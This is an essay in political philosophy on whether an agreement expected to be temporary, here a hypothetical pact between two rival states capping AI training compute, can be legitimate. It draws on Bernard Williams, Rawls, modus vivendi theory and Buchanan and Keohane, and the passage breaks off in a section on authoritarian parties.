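# Whether an agreement expected to be temporary can still be legitimate

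## Stability, legitimacy and the ways an agreement can be temporary

Philosophers usually call a political order or agreement legitimate when those under it have adequate reason to accept its authority. This definition sets no minimum duration, but political theorists have tended to treat legitimacy and durability as closely related, partly because an order that nobody has reason to accept tends to collapse, and partly because it is hard to see what authority rules could have if everyone were already planning for their end. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty have made the relationship between legitimacy and durability a practical concern.

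Suppose two rival states sign a pact that limits how powerful their AI systems may become, and both expect it to last no more than a few years. Does that expectation weaken the pact's authority while it is in force?

One reason to suspect that it does comes from Joseph Raz's account of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises. For Raz, a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, rather than just adding another. If the pact has authority in this sense, a minister who would like a bigger AI system does not reconsider each month whether the limit is still worth keeping. But a minister who expects the pact to collapse has an obvious motive to reconsider it.

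However, plenty of authority is temporary and seems no less legitimate for it. A substitute teacher whose job ends on Friday can still set homework on Monday. But the comparison makes the pact look better supported than it is, because the teacher is backed by a school that will still be there next week, whereas two rival states have at most a body of treaty law that neither can force the other to obey.

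### Legitimacy, stability, justice and modus vivendi

"Legitimate" has a normative sense and a descriptive one. In the normative sense, power is legitimate when it meets some standard of justification. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, power is legitimate when people believe that it is. A man in a yellow vest who charges drivers to park in a field has descriptive legitimacy as long as they believe he is the attendant, but he lacks normative legitimacy if nobody authorized him to collect the money.

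The puzzle about the pact concerns legitimacy in the normative sense, but people's beliefs still matter to it. Political realists, who hold that standards for politics should come from politics itself and not from a prior morality, are wary of separating normative legitimacy too sharply from people's beliefs. The best-known realist test is Bernard Williams's basic legitimation demand, which requires a power to offer each person subject to it an acceptable justification. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a power relationship is legitimate because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate. Horton (2019), in *Modus vivendi and political legitimacy*, likewise bases legitimacy on the judgements of those subject to an arrangement. If this is even roughly right, any justification of the pact has to start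 partly from a widely shared belief that it will soon end.

Stability is the tendency of an order or agreement to persist and to recover from shocks. A family that has collected protection money from the same street for thirty years runs a stable arrangement, and no shopkeeper on that street has reason to accept its authority. A residents' committee in its first month may have every right to run the communal garden and still fold after one bad meeting. There is a causal link all the same: Weber thought that faith in an order produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does. Fear and dependence can also keep an arrangement going. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, imagines a poor state called Haplessburg that joins an international arrangement for natural resources and protection, grows steadily weaker inside it, and ends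 up unable to leave even when membership no longer serves it. An observer who saw only that Haplessburg kept complying could easily mistake its position for acceptance. (McKittrick-Sweitzer expects such arrangements to break down eventually, because a trapped state may decide to fight its way out.)

Justice concerns whether people get what they are due. Suppose a properly elected tennis club committee sets fees that are unfair to junior members. The juniors have a complaint about justice, but they probably still owe the fees. John Rawls treated legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice, so that just institutions are always legitimate but an institution can be legitimate without being just. Philip Pettit denied that justice guarantees legitimacy. He argued that a just order can lack legitimacy if the state imposes it in the wrong way, much as a club member who seizes the accounts has no authority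 to set fees, even fair ones. On either view, showing that a pact's terms are somewhat unfair is not enough to show that it lacks authority.

A modus vivendi (Latin for "way of living") is an arrangement that parties in conflict accept as a way to live together, for whatever reasons each has. Two flatmates who dislike each other and agree to use the kitchen at different times have one. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) took a treaty between two states with opposed aims as the typical case. Each makes sure that, as things stand, neither would gain by violating the terms. Each then complies out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But both are ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change. Rawls's historical example was religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the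 sixteenth century. Both faiths held that rulers should suppress heresy, so toleration would last only until one of them became dominant.

For this reason, Rawls thought a modus vivendi was a poor foundation for a society. He wanted a stronger kind of stability, in which each side would keep supporting the shared terms even if it became the more powerful one. Realists view the idea more favorably. Fumagalli (2022), in *Modus Vivendi Arrangements, Stability, and the All-Subjected Principle*, describes a modus vivendi as second best and open to revision, something the parties accept grudgingly because they prefer it to disorder. Horton goes further and bases an account of legitimacy on this kind of acceptance. Rawls's objection is, on its face, about stability. The dispute is over the further premise needed to conclude that a treaty has no authority now because it will not survive a shift in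 power.

### A cap on training compute

The pact limits frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Developers train such a system by running a program over enormous amounts of data and adjusting the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is more than twenty times as large, though speculative. Training runs of that size need great numbers of specialised chips, which makes compute a natural thing for a treaty to cap. Most such proposals are motivated by a long-term worry about superintelligence, an AI that would outperform humans at practically every intellectual task and that its makers might be unable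 to control.

A cap on compute slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, because better data and algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. For example, Epoch's figures show that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4. Yet it scores 145 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4.

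The running example simplifies a scenario that Finke (2026) works through in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. State A leads State B in AI by seven months. Both agree not to train any system with more than a stated amount of compute. Neither can switch off the other's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating is damage to the cheating state's reputation. A and B are the parties to the pact. Its subjects include everyone it affects, whether or not their government signed, such as a patient who waits longer for a drug that better AI might have found.

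The seven-month gap is the average by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 on Epoch's index, with a low of four months and a high of fourteen. Both governments expect B to catch up. A cap near the current frontier binds the leader first and leaves B room to grow, and B can keep improving its algorithms in the meantime. Recent events also suggest that the follower can catch up. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre judged that the newest model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek was about eight months behind. By July another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had outranked a model that had been Anthropic's flagship only weeks earlier, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. One ranking isn't enough to support that headline, and six days later DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain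 ground* (2026) still put the lag at a few months, down from as much as five years.

The pact remains hypothetical. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement. The pact comes in four versions, which differ in how it ends and in what each side knows about the ending.

- The fixed-term pact ends five years after signing. A and B both know the date, and each knows that the other knows it. Neither knows which of them will be ahead when it arrives.
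- The conditional pact ends when a stated safety condition is met, for instance when a council of experts appointed by both sides finds that the danger has fallen far enough. Finke calls a clause of this type a relaxation condition when meeting it loosens the limits, and a termination condition when meeting it ends the agreement for good. Both sides know the condition. Neither knows when it will come true, or whether it ever will.
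- The expected-exit pact has no end date, but everyone openly expects B to leave once it has drawn level, since terms that B accepted from behind will no longer suit it. A knows this and signs anyway. B knows that A knows.
- The secret-exit pact can have exactly the same text, and B can leave in exactly the same month. Here B has planned the departure from the start and has not told A, who believes that B means to stay. A may have the general suspicions that rivals always have, but it has not signed on the understanding that B will go.

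The five-year term is more than eight times as long as A's lead, and that mismatch is much of why the subject is pressing. Rawls had in mind arrangements that last for generations, and the arms-control treaties of the last century ran for many years. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a fifteen-year term. In AI, the facts that make a set of terms acceptable can change before the officials who negotiated them have left office. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Five years at that pace would add 70 points, roughly two and a half times the gap between the first GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of late 2025. A cap would presumably slow this growth, but no one knows by how much. Finke adds that governments will probably revise their view of AI's risks and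 benefits faster than in other areas of policy, so the parties' reasons for signing may change as quickly as the technology.

### Expiry, renegotiation and breach

People can expect an agreement to be temporary in at least three different ways. One tenant will move out when the lease ends in June. Another plans to stay but ask for a lower rent in June. A third plans to disappear in March owing two months' rent. None of them expects the present lease to last, but a landlord would feel very differently about each.

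Someone who expects an agreement to expire as written expects the parties to keep it until then. So it is odd to treat expiry as a sign of weak authority without first asking whether the approaching date changes how the parties behave. Someone who expects renegotiation expects the current terms to be replaced, but also expects the parties to keep dealing with each other under agreed terms. This is normal for a modus vivendi on Fumagalli's account, which counts the revised deal as a new modus vivendi if enough parties prefer it both to disorder and to the old deal. Someone who expects a breach, by contrast, doubts whether the parties will obey the agreement.

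The three are not always separate in real treaties. Finke recounts that before START's fifteen-year term ended, the Soviet Union collapsed and Washington and Moscow negotiated a further agreement, which they later replaced with New START. That treaty had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended by five years. Russia then suspended its participation, alleging American noncompliance, and the treaty has since expired. An observer who called New START temporary in 2010 would have been right, but the word could have meant several different things.

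Withdrawal is harder to classify, because the state that leaves may see it as a permitted exit while the states that stay see it as a breach. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal if extraordinary events had jeopardised a party's supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has a similar clause, in 2003. Many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

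The fixed-term pact is a case of expected expiry, and so is the conditional pact unless the parties disagree about whether the condition has been met. In the secret-exit pact, B foresees a breach and A does not. The expected-exit pact does not fit clearly into either category, and its legal position depends partly on what the parties intended. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no rule on termination or withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. If the expected-exit pact has no such rule, the parties' open expectation that B will leave is at least some evidence that they meant to permit it, though one can foresee a departure without consenting to it. B's secret plan to leave in the secret-exit pact is not evidence of a shared intention.

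Article 62 allows a state, under strict conditions, to leave a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A and B both foresee that B will catch up, so neither could easily cite that later as a reason to leave.

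## Bernard Williams's test of legitimacy and the time at which it applies

Treaty law determines when A and B may leave their pact, but not whether they have good reason to treat the cap as binding until then. On such questions, realists usually start from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He set out his test of legitimacy in *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, a paper he first gave in 1996, which opens his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed*. Williams (2005) complained that political philosophers tend to practise a kind of applied morality, in which they work out what is right and then expect politics either to bring it about or to stay within its limits. He wanted a standard that comes from politics itself.

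### The first political question

Williams took his starting point from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a government would live in constant fear of one another. For Williams, the first political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. He called it first because people need some answer to it before they can settle, or even raise, any other question.

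Williams wrote that a solution to the "first" problem is "required all the time", not just once in a society's early days, and that what will work depends on historical circumstances. He repeated the point in an essay on human rights, adding that people in long-settled countries easily forget it. Even in those countries, he thought, people keep arguing about what entitles the state to use force and what it may use force for.

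Williams must have meant "required all the time" to say that people need some arrangement that keeps order at every moment, though the phrase could also mean that they need a single arrangement that keeps order for ever. Similarly, a hospital ward needs a nurse on duty at every hour of the night, but it can be a different nurse at different hours. Williams was explaining why no society can solve the problem once and for all, which would be an odd thing to say if he were asking for a permanent solution, and no order in history has supplied one.

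### The basic legitimation demand

Williams thought that an army that keeps a city quiet by shooting people at random does not answer the first question. It creates order in a sense, but terror is a large part of what people wanted to escape. Even Hobbes, who allowed rulers enormous power, wanted a state in order to save people from terror.

Williams's historical example is Sparta, which held down a conquered population called the helots. Spartan citizens openly regarded the helots as enemies, and in at least one period new officials declared war on them again when they took office. Williams concluded that this was a war within a state's borders, and that the helots were just fighting back when they "revolted".

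If one group's power over another is supposed to cure violence, someone has to be able to explain how it differs from that violence. This is the basic legitimation demand, and "We won" does not meet it. The explanation has to be fit to give to the people with less power, to onlookers, and to the children who grow up under the arrangement. Those in power owe it to each of their subjects, by which Williams meant everyone they think they may rightfully coerce.

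The demand applies only when someone who coerces others also claims authority over them. A mugger who only wants a wallet claims no authority. But if he tells his victim that she has no right to resist, and calls on passers-by to condemn her for resisting, he is claiming more than superior strength and owes her a reason. Williams held that a state is always in this position towards its subjects, since it forbids them to fight back and treats them as wrongdoers if they do.

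A regime could try to meet the demand by training people to accept its justification. Williams blocked this with the critical theory principle, under which acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced that acceptance. (The name recalls the Frankfurt School, a group of social critics interested in how domination shapes the beliefs of the dominated.) He admitted that the hard part is deciding what "produced" means. Governments make children go to school, and schools shape what children believe, but few people would say that this discredits everything a pupil learns about the constitution. In a footnote to a later essay, he suggested that one thing that matters is how people would regard a belief if they knew how they had come by it.

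The explanation must also make sense as a justification to the people concerned, in their own time and place. Williams thought that some states before the modern age were legitimate. A medieval king could give his subjects a justification of his authority that made sense to them, even though it would persuade hardly anyone today. Williams compared lecturing such a king about individual rights to imagining "Kant at the court of King Arthur". But "now and around here", he thought, only some form of liberal government can meet the demand, because most people no longer believe the older stories about divinely ordained hierarchies.

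A justification can therefore stop being convincing over time. Williams described how defenders of a traditional hierarchy may at first make a decent case for it, until eventually only fanatics can believe them. The arguments on each side may have changed little, but the historical setting has changed, and with it whether the old explanation makes sense.

### An argument about timing

Williams was not writing about agreements with an end date. His account does, however, supply the premises of an argument about them:

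1. A power is legitimate or illegitimate at a particular time.
2. Whether it is legitimate at that time depends on whether it can then offer those under it a justification that makes sense to them as one.
3. The demand does not require a power to last, or to be expected to last.
4. So the expectation that a power will end does not, by itself, make it illegitimate now.

Williams's remark about needing a solution all the time supports the premise about timing, as does his account of how justifications stop convincing people over time. The best evidence is his passage on non-liberal states that rest on myths. As criticism and outside information spread, he wrote, such a regime may be unable to survive without coercion, and it will "then begin to encounter" the problem of legitimation. A shrewd observer might foresee this decades ahead, but Williams dates the problem from when the regime needs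 coercion to survive.

Williams mentions stability in the same passage. He says that if most people in a state still accept its justification and seem likely to go on doing so, the usual conditions for a justified revolt will not be met. But he is discussing what outsiders should consider before they call a foreign state illegitimate, a judgment that can have serious practical consequences. This does not amount to saying that a state must be stable to be legitimate.

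The premise about timing can count against a temporary agreement. If legitimacy has to hold at each moment, a pact that had it in the first year can lose it in the third, with two years still to run. If researchers showed by then that the danger from large AI systems had been imaginary, officials who kept enforcing the cap couldn't defend themselves by pointing to the expiry date.

### Does the demand rest on morality or on consensus?

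The argument would be undermined if Williams's demand relied on hidden premises. If it assumed a moral theory, that theory might include a view about how long a good order should last. And if it required everyone to agree, anyone who disliked short-lived arrangements could veto them. Matt Sleat, a political theorist, suspected that Williams depended on both morality and consensus.

Sleat (2010), in *Bernard Williams and the possibility of a realist political theory*, asked why a power should owe a justification to each person it coerces. Many regimes have thought they owed one only to people of the right religion, tribe or class. If slaves don't matter morally, it is hard to see why anyone should care that their slavery has not been justified to them. Williams therefore seemed to need the premise that all persons matter, the same premise from which the liberals he criticised begin. Sleat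 suggested revising Williams's demand so that a power must justify itself only to the appropriate people, with each society's history and values determining who they are.

In *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013), Hall defends Williams by arguing that a state owes a justification to the people over whom it claims authority. A state that tells people they are obliged to obey but gives no reason why contradicts itself, and we can see this without first assuming that everyone matters. On this view, Sparta owed the helots no justification because it never asked for their allegiance. Williams did not think this excused the Spartans, and wrote that slavery of that kind surely violates rights. Hall's argument is a good reading of Williams, who says in another essay that the state owes a justification to each person from whom it expects allegiance. But it also makes the test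 weaker than it first appears, because a ruler can avoid having to justify anything to people by calling them enemies.

Sleat's objection about consensus began with Williams's slogan that legitimacy plus modernity equals liberalism. The slogan works only if people broadly agree about what modern life is like and what follows from it, and they don't. Marxists see modern capitalism as an argument for common ownership, and anarchists see the modern state as an argument for having no state. Where people do agree, governments have usually helped produce the agreement, through schools and laws among other means, so it might not count under the critical theory principle.

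Hall answered that Williams never required everyone to accept a justification. Williams says that some people will not, because they are anarchists, bandits or just unreasonable, and that the people to be satisfied should include "a substantial number". Hall also distinguished an acceptable order from the best one. A libertarian and a social democrat may each think the other's ideal state would be unjust, but both can still regard the state they live in as a tolerable way of sharing a country with people who hold the other's views.

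Sleat (2014), in *Legitimacy in Realist Thought*, withdrew the claim that everyone must accept the justification, and thanked Hall for the correction. Hall and Sleat (2017) then made the realist case in *Ethics, morality and the case for realist political theory*. Sleat still held that no state is legitimate to everyone it rules, so every state rules some people partly by force, and that states help to create the acceptance they rely on. But he thought it too crude to say that any such influence makes a state illegitimate. On this view, Williams's principle still needs a good deal of work.

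Hall and Sleat also differ on what makes a state legitimate, which bears directly on the AI pact. Hall wrote that subjects confer legitimacy on a state and that their opinions set the conditions for legitimacy. Sleat held in 2014 that people's recognition of a state is a likely effect of its legitimacy and does not create it. He adopted Beetham's test, by which a state is legitimate if its people's beliefs can justify it.

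People can accept an arrangement that is not acceptable to them, because acceptability depends on how well its justification fits their own standards. A prisoner whom the guards have drilled into praising the warden accepts a regime that may be quite unacceptable by his own standards. Conversely, a driver who objects to every speed limit may be rejecting one that his own views about children's safety support. Hall's distinction between acceptable and best concerns how demanding the test of legitimacy is. It leaves open whether the test is met when people actually approve or when they have reasons to approve.

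Even if Sleat was right in 2010 that Williams's demand for legitimation rests on the idea that all persons matter, it's hard to find a hidden premise about duration in it. A government can treat people as if they matter under rules that expire in June. A requirement of unanimous agreement would rule out permanent pacts as well as fixed-term ones.

Rawls's is the moral theory that could count against the legitimacy of a temporary agreement, because it demands a stability that outlasts shifts in power. Williams objected to this demand. He thought that what holds a diverse society together was a question for history and sociology, and that Rawls had given it a moral answer. He also disliked Rawls's dismissive phrase "a mere modus vivendi", and remarked in a footnote that people who enjoy a modus vivendi are already lucky.

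The philosopher Charles Larmore objected that any justification a state gives for itself must include some moral idea about the just use of force. Sleat largely agreed, but replied that this is compatible with realism, because the need for a justification still arises within politics even when the answer draws on morality. If so, a society's moral ideas could include one about duration. People who believed that only perpetual oaths are binding would see no sense in a five-year pact as a source of authority, and by Williams's test it would have no authority among them. The premise about duration should therefore say that the demand does not require permanence everywhere and always. Governments today routinely sign fixed-term treaties, so this exception probably doesn't apply to the AI pact.

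### Forecasts of collapse

A more serious difficulty is that safety and trust, which are on Williams's own list of goods, are partly about the future, since people do not feel safe now if they expect to be attacked in an hour.

A forecast of collapse can make a power's justification unacceptable in the present. Suppose a militia controls a valley in April. It keeps the peace and demands food from the farmers, and it tells them that in return they will be able to bring in their harvest. Everyone expects a stronger army to drive it out in July, before the harvest is ripe. The farmers can therefore reject the militia's justification in April, even though it is keeping order then.

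Williams would probably have agreed with the farmer. He wrote an essay on what the political theorist Judith Shklar called the liberalism of fear, which is concerned above all with preventing cruelty and terror. In it he says that anyone pursuing such a politics must also ask how secure its achievements are. Hall, drawing on David Hume, makes the related point that obeying a state stops making sense if it stops securing the goods that people want a state for. Hume and Hall are talking about a state that has already failed, but a farmer who has to decide in April what to plant can reasonably apply their point to a state that is about to fail.

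But Williams also says that nothing is safe and that the task never ends. If the prospect of collapse were enough to defeat legitimacy, nothing would be legitimate. So whether a forecast of collapse defeats legitimacy must depend on how it bears on the justification.

Suppose the militia had instead told the farmers that it could hold the road until the end of June, giving them time to move their families and animals out of the valley, and that it needed food to do so. Everyone still knows the army is coming in July, but the farmers now have a reason to hand over flour that still holds if the army comes. The militia is expected to last equally long in both versions, so how long it is expected to last can't be what makes the first explanation fail.

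The premise about duration therefore holds in a more careful form. A power does not have to promise that it will last, but its justification has to be compatible with how long people reasonably expect it to last. This can be quite restrictive. If everyone expects a pact to end in five years, a government could hardly use the goal of permanently ending the AI race to justify ordering a company to destroy data centres that would take ten years to replace. A pact that everyone expected to end within days could hardly secure anything, so there is presumably some minimum duration. The justification must also cover what happens after the pact ends, just as patients still need a nurse after one nurse's shift ends. If the pact's expiry would leave people in more danger than they would have faced without it, its defenders have to account for that.

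Forecasts may also weaken legitimacy without destroying it. Williams thought that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that dividing states into legitimate and illegitimate ones is artificial, though useful for some purposes. How much a pessimistic forecast should count then depends on how much of the justification rests on future benefits. A rule that benefits people every day loses little of its justification if they expect it to be gone next year, while a pension scheme loses nearly all of its justification if they expect it to go bankrupt before they retire.

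### The fixed-term pact and the secret-exit pact

Governments may or may not owe each other justifications of this kind, but they plainly coerce their own companies, so the test is easiest to apply inside State A. Suppose an AI company there wants to train a system larger than the fixed-term pact allows, and A's government threatens to seize the company's chips.

The government can tell the company that an unrestrained race might produce systems that nobody can control, that the company's competitors in B are under the same limit, and that five years will give safety researchers time to catch up. It can also say that the limit will end on a date stated in the treaty. None of this explanation requires the pact to last beyond that date. The company may believe that another policy would be better, but the test requires only that the arrangement be acceptable. The company may also believe that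 the government exaggerates the danger. If it is right, that would cast doubt on the cap's legitimacy, but it would cast the same doubt on a permanent cap.

The government could still fail the critical theory principle. If A had jailed the scientists who doubted the danger, or shut down the newspapers that quoted them, public support for the cap would count for very little. The fixed-term pact could therefore fail Williams's test in any of the ways that other uses of power can, but its end date does not add another way to fail.

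Suppose that in the secret-exit pact, B plans to leave exactly five years after signing and keeps to the cap until then. The pact then imposes the same limit for the same length of time as the fixed-term pact. If A asks how long B means to stay, B can point to the text of the fixed-term pact, but in the secret-exit pact B cannot answer truthfully without putting A's agreement at risk. If B owes A a justification at all, the one it has given in the secret-exit pact depends on A not knowing something that A would consider decisive.

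It's hard to say which part of Williams's test B has failed. A accepts the pact, so if legitimacy depended only on the opinion of those concerned, nothing would be wrong until the secret came out. Acceptability seems a better guide, but if it means being justifiable in terms of A's beliefs, the pact could still pass, because A believes that B intends to stay. The critical theory principle doesn't quite fit either, because it concerns acceptance produced by coercive power, and B has deceived A without coercing it.

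The most promising candidate is the suggestion in Williams's footnote about how people would regard a belief if they knew where it came from. A would give up its belief at once if it learned that B had encouraged the belief to get a signature. This extends the footnote from domination to deceit, but Williams had related worries about concealment. He argued that governments are inclined to hide their illegitimate acts, so citizens need true information to check them. Hall, following the political theorist Mark Philp, treats secrecy as a symptom of missing authority. The Nazi regime carried out its worst policies in secret, and Philp argues that it would have forfeited its claim to rule by making them public. B's plan is far less grave, but B too would lose its standing if it announced the plan.

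The parties can still keep some things from each other, because Williams distinguished secrecy from lying. A person may have no right to be told about something, but if someone does tell her about it, she has a right to the truth. B can keep its chip designs secret without weakening the pact, because A's reasons for complying depend on what A believes about B's intention to stay, not on what it believes about the designs.

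Officials in State A tell the company that B is committed to the cap, and they believe it because B has deceived them. Williams had a category for justifications that are unsound but that people can "decently" suppose to be sound. He had in mind traditional societies whose members sincerely share a mistaken belief, but the description seems to suit A's officials too, as long as they know nothing of the plan. Once the minister reads an intelligence report about it, she can't go on giving the company the old justification, even if B has not yet trained anything above the limit. She needs a new one, perhaps that the cap is worth keeping for as long as B happens to observe it, which is roughly what she would have told the company under the expected-exit pact.

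## To whom an agreement between states must be justified

A's minister owes the company an explanation because her government rules the company. It is less obvious that A owes one to B, because Williams formulated the basic legitimation demand for a state and the people it rules, and neither A nor B rules the other. If the "power" is a pact between governments, the governments that sign it, the people they govern, and outsiders affected by it might each claim a justification.

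Adding a third country to the example helps show what A and B might owe outsiders. State C makes no advanced chips and buys them from A. A and B fear that companies will move their training runs to C, so they agree to sell C chips only if it limits training runs to a tenth of the size they allow themselves. C took no part in the talks and has not signed the agreement.

### Two readings of a treaty

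On one view, a treaty is an agreement between equals and needs only the consent of the parties, just as two neighbours can agree not to play music after ten without the approval of anyone else on the street. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses a related but more sophisticated view, on which states have moral discretion over whether to enter an international agreement. Lefkowitz counts this discretion as an advantage over global democracy when some states have more at stake than others, presumably because a state with a lot to lose can decline a treaty but could be outvoted in a world assembly.

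This reading seems about right for A and B. Each has to keep to the cap because it promised to, and neither claims a right to command the other, so Williams's demand hardly arises between them. But the freedom to decline doesn't help C, since the limit affects it anyway.

Fossen (2017), in *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract*, distinguishes horizontal relations among groups from vertical relations between authorities and the people under them. On the second reading, a treaty also has a vertical side, because governments use it to exercise power over people, and it must therefore be justified to those people.

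Refusing to sell chips can be an exercise of power, even though shops turn customers away all the time. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), the philosopher Avishai Margalit counts a credible threat as coercion, roughly, if it leaves the threatened party with only options that are noticeably worse than those it had before. C used to be able to buy chips and train what it liked with them. Now it has to give up one or the other, so A and B are coercing it. If they add that C would be wrong to smuggle chips, they are also claiming authority, and by Williams's criterion they owe C a reason. If they claim no authority and treat C only as a rival to keep down, they escape Williams's demand in the same way as the Spartans, but this reflects badly on them.

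Fossen also warns against seeing authorities only as a way to resolve other people's conflicts. In early 2011 Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, told his people to choose between chaos and stability, although much of the violence came from his own regime's campaign against the protesters. An AI pact invites a similar suspicion, because A and B would offer to protect the world from a race they are running. Even if the danger is real, people in C can fairly ask why the two states that created it should decide who bears the burden of reducing it.

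### The all-subjected principle

The all-subjected principle from democratic theory fits the second reading. In Eva Erman's formulation, which Fumagalli quotes, it holds that all those subject to laws "should have a say in their making". The rival all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The AI company is subject to the cap in Erman's sense, because officials can seize its chips, while the patient who waits longer for a drug is only affected. C falls somewhere in between, because officials from A and B cannot seize anything there, but the chip rule works much like a law.

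Realists who defend modus vivendi also say that everyone subject to an arrangement must accept it. Their reason, as Fumagalli reconstructs it, is more about stability than rights, since people who never accepted an arrangement are more likely to disrupt it. This gives A and B a practical reason to consult C even if they don't care about its people, because C could shelter smugglers or start making its own chips.

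Fumagalli doubts that realists can establish the principle without a moral premise. Democrats start from the idea that people are entitled to govern themselves, so a group has a claim to a say even if it has not managed to make its objections known. Realists reject moral starting points like this, so they have to show that everyone under an arrangement can object and be heard, which is rarely true. Some groups cannot object safely, and others are ignored when they do. If realists hear no objection and assume acceptance, the arrangement may turn out to be neither accepted nor stable.

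As a repair, Fumagalli suggests counting only those who intend to go along with the search for a stable settlement and to keep living with some of its constraints. This avoids the democratic premise, but it seems to make the agreement too easy for A and B to justify. If C rejects any settlement that limits its computing, C's acceptance no longer matters, although C has the most obvious complaint.

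The principle also cannot plausibly give everyone a veto over an AI pact, because having no pact is not a neutral default. If A and B keep racing, people in C bear whatever risks the race creates without being asked for their consent. As under Williams's test, subjects have a more plausible claim to an acceptable justification than to a right of refusal.

A short term makes the pact slightly easier to justify under the all-subjected principle. Fumagalli notes that some democratic theorists base people's claim to a say on how long they have lived under an authority and will continue to, which is roughly why a resident can vote in a city's elections and a tourist cannot. On this view, five years under the chip rule gives C a weaker claim than fifty would. A short pact also reduces a mismatch Fumagalli worries about between the people whose views shaped an arrangement and the people who now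 live under it. After fifty years, most of those living under a treaty would have been children or unborn when it was signed.

### Buchanan and Keohane's three standards

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a test of legitimacy between the consent of states and worldwide democracy. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which keep issuing rules after states have set them up. A pact that consists of a number and a date is a borderline case for their test. The conditional pact fits better, because its expert council would keep making decisions that bind other people.

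Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of an institution's legitimacy because many governments violate their own citizens' human rights and lack legitimacy at home. When such a government signs, "there is no legitimacy to transfer". The consent of democracies carries more weight, but a weak democracy may have no practical alternative to joining an institution, and democratic governments answer to their own voters and not to foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution needs the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, and they suggest that states could give it by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. An end date counts in a pact's favour here, because a fixed-term pact lapses unless both sides agree to renew it, which comes close to periodic reaffirmation.

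Beyond consent, they set three standards. Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, which they define mainly as violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. The word "persist" leaves room for an institution that does wrong and then corrects itself, but it probably doesn't excuse a pact for being short. If the chip rule kept life-saving equipment out of C's hospitals for all five years of the pact and nobody fixed it, the pact would have persisted in injustice.

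Comparative benefit means that an institution must provide goods that people could not otherwise get. The institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without violating basic rights or being too hard to adopt. Buchanan and Keohane judge this benefit by the current situation, so a pact that makes people safer this year can meet the standard this year, whatever happens later. Duration matters mainly because it affects whether switching is practical. For example, a better treaty that would take four years to negotiate is not a feasible alternative to a pact with two years left.

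Institutional integrity means that an institution's conduct matches its professed goals and procedures. A cited example of failure is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most damning charge was that UN bodies had not followed their own accountability procedures.

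Of the three, integrity is the most sensitive to duration. Buchanan and Keohane call it more forward-looking than comparative benefit, because it gives people reason to expect an institution to keep delivering even if its goals change. But a temporary institution can still have integrity. The parties to the fixed-term pact promise five years of restraint, and can keep that promise. In the secret-exit pact, by contrast, B's plan guarantees that what the parties do will differ from what they profess.

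Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the standards it meets, and the more fully it meets them. They don't treat the standards as strict requirements, so an institution might fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives were grim and it had the means and the will to improve.

Buchanan and Keohane also saw that outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the standards. They therefore want institutions to justify their more controversial policies in public, and they presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the relevant information, much as a buyer distrusts a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the engine. This would be awkward for an AI pact, because its inspectors would handle military and commercial secrets, but the council could at least publish its reasons for deciding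 that the danger had or hadn't fallen. C would not need a vote on this account, because Buchanan and Keohane do not require everyone affected to take part, but it would need enough information to challenge what A and B tell it.

### When a party is authoritarian

Suppose that State B holds no free elections and its government runs the television stations. The government signs the pact, newsreaders praise it for a month, and a poll finds that 95 percent of the population approves.

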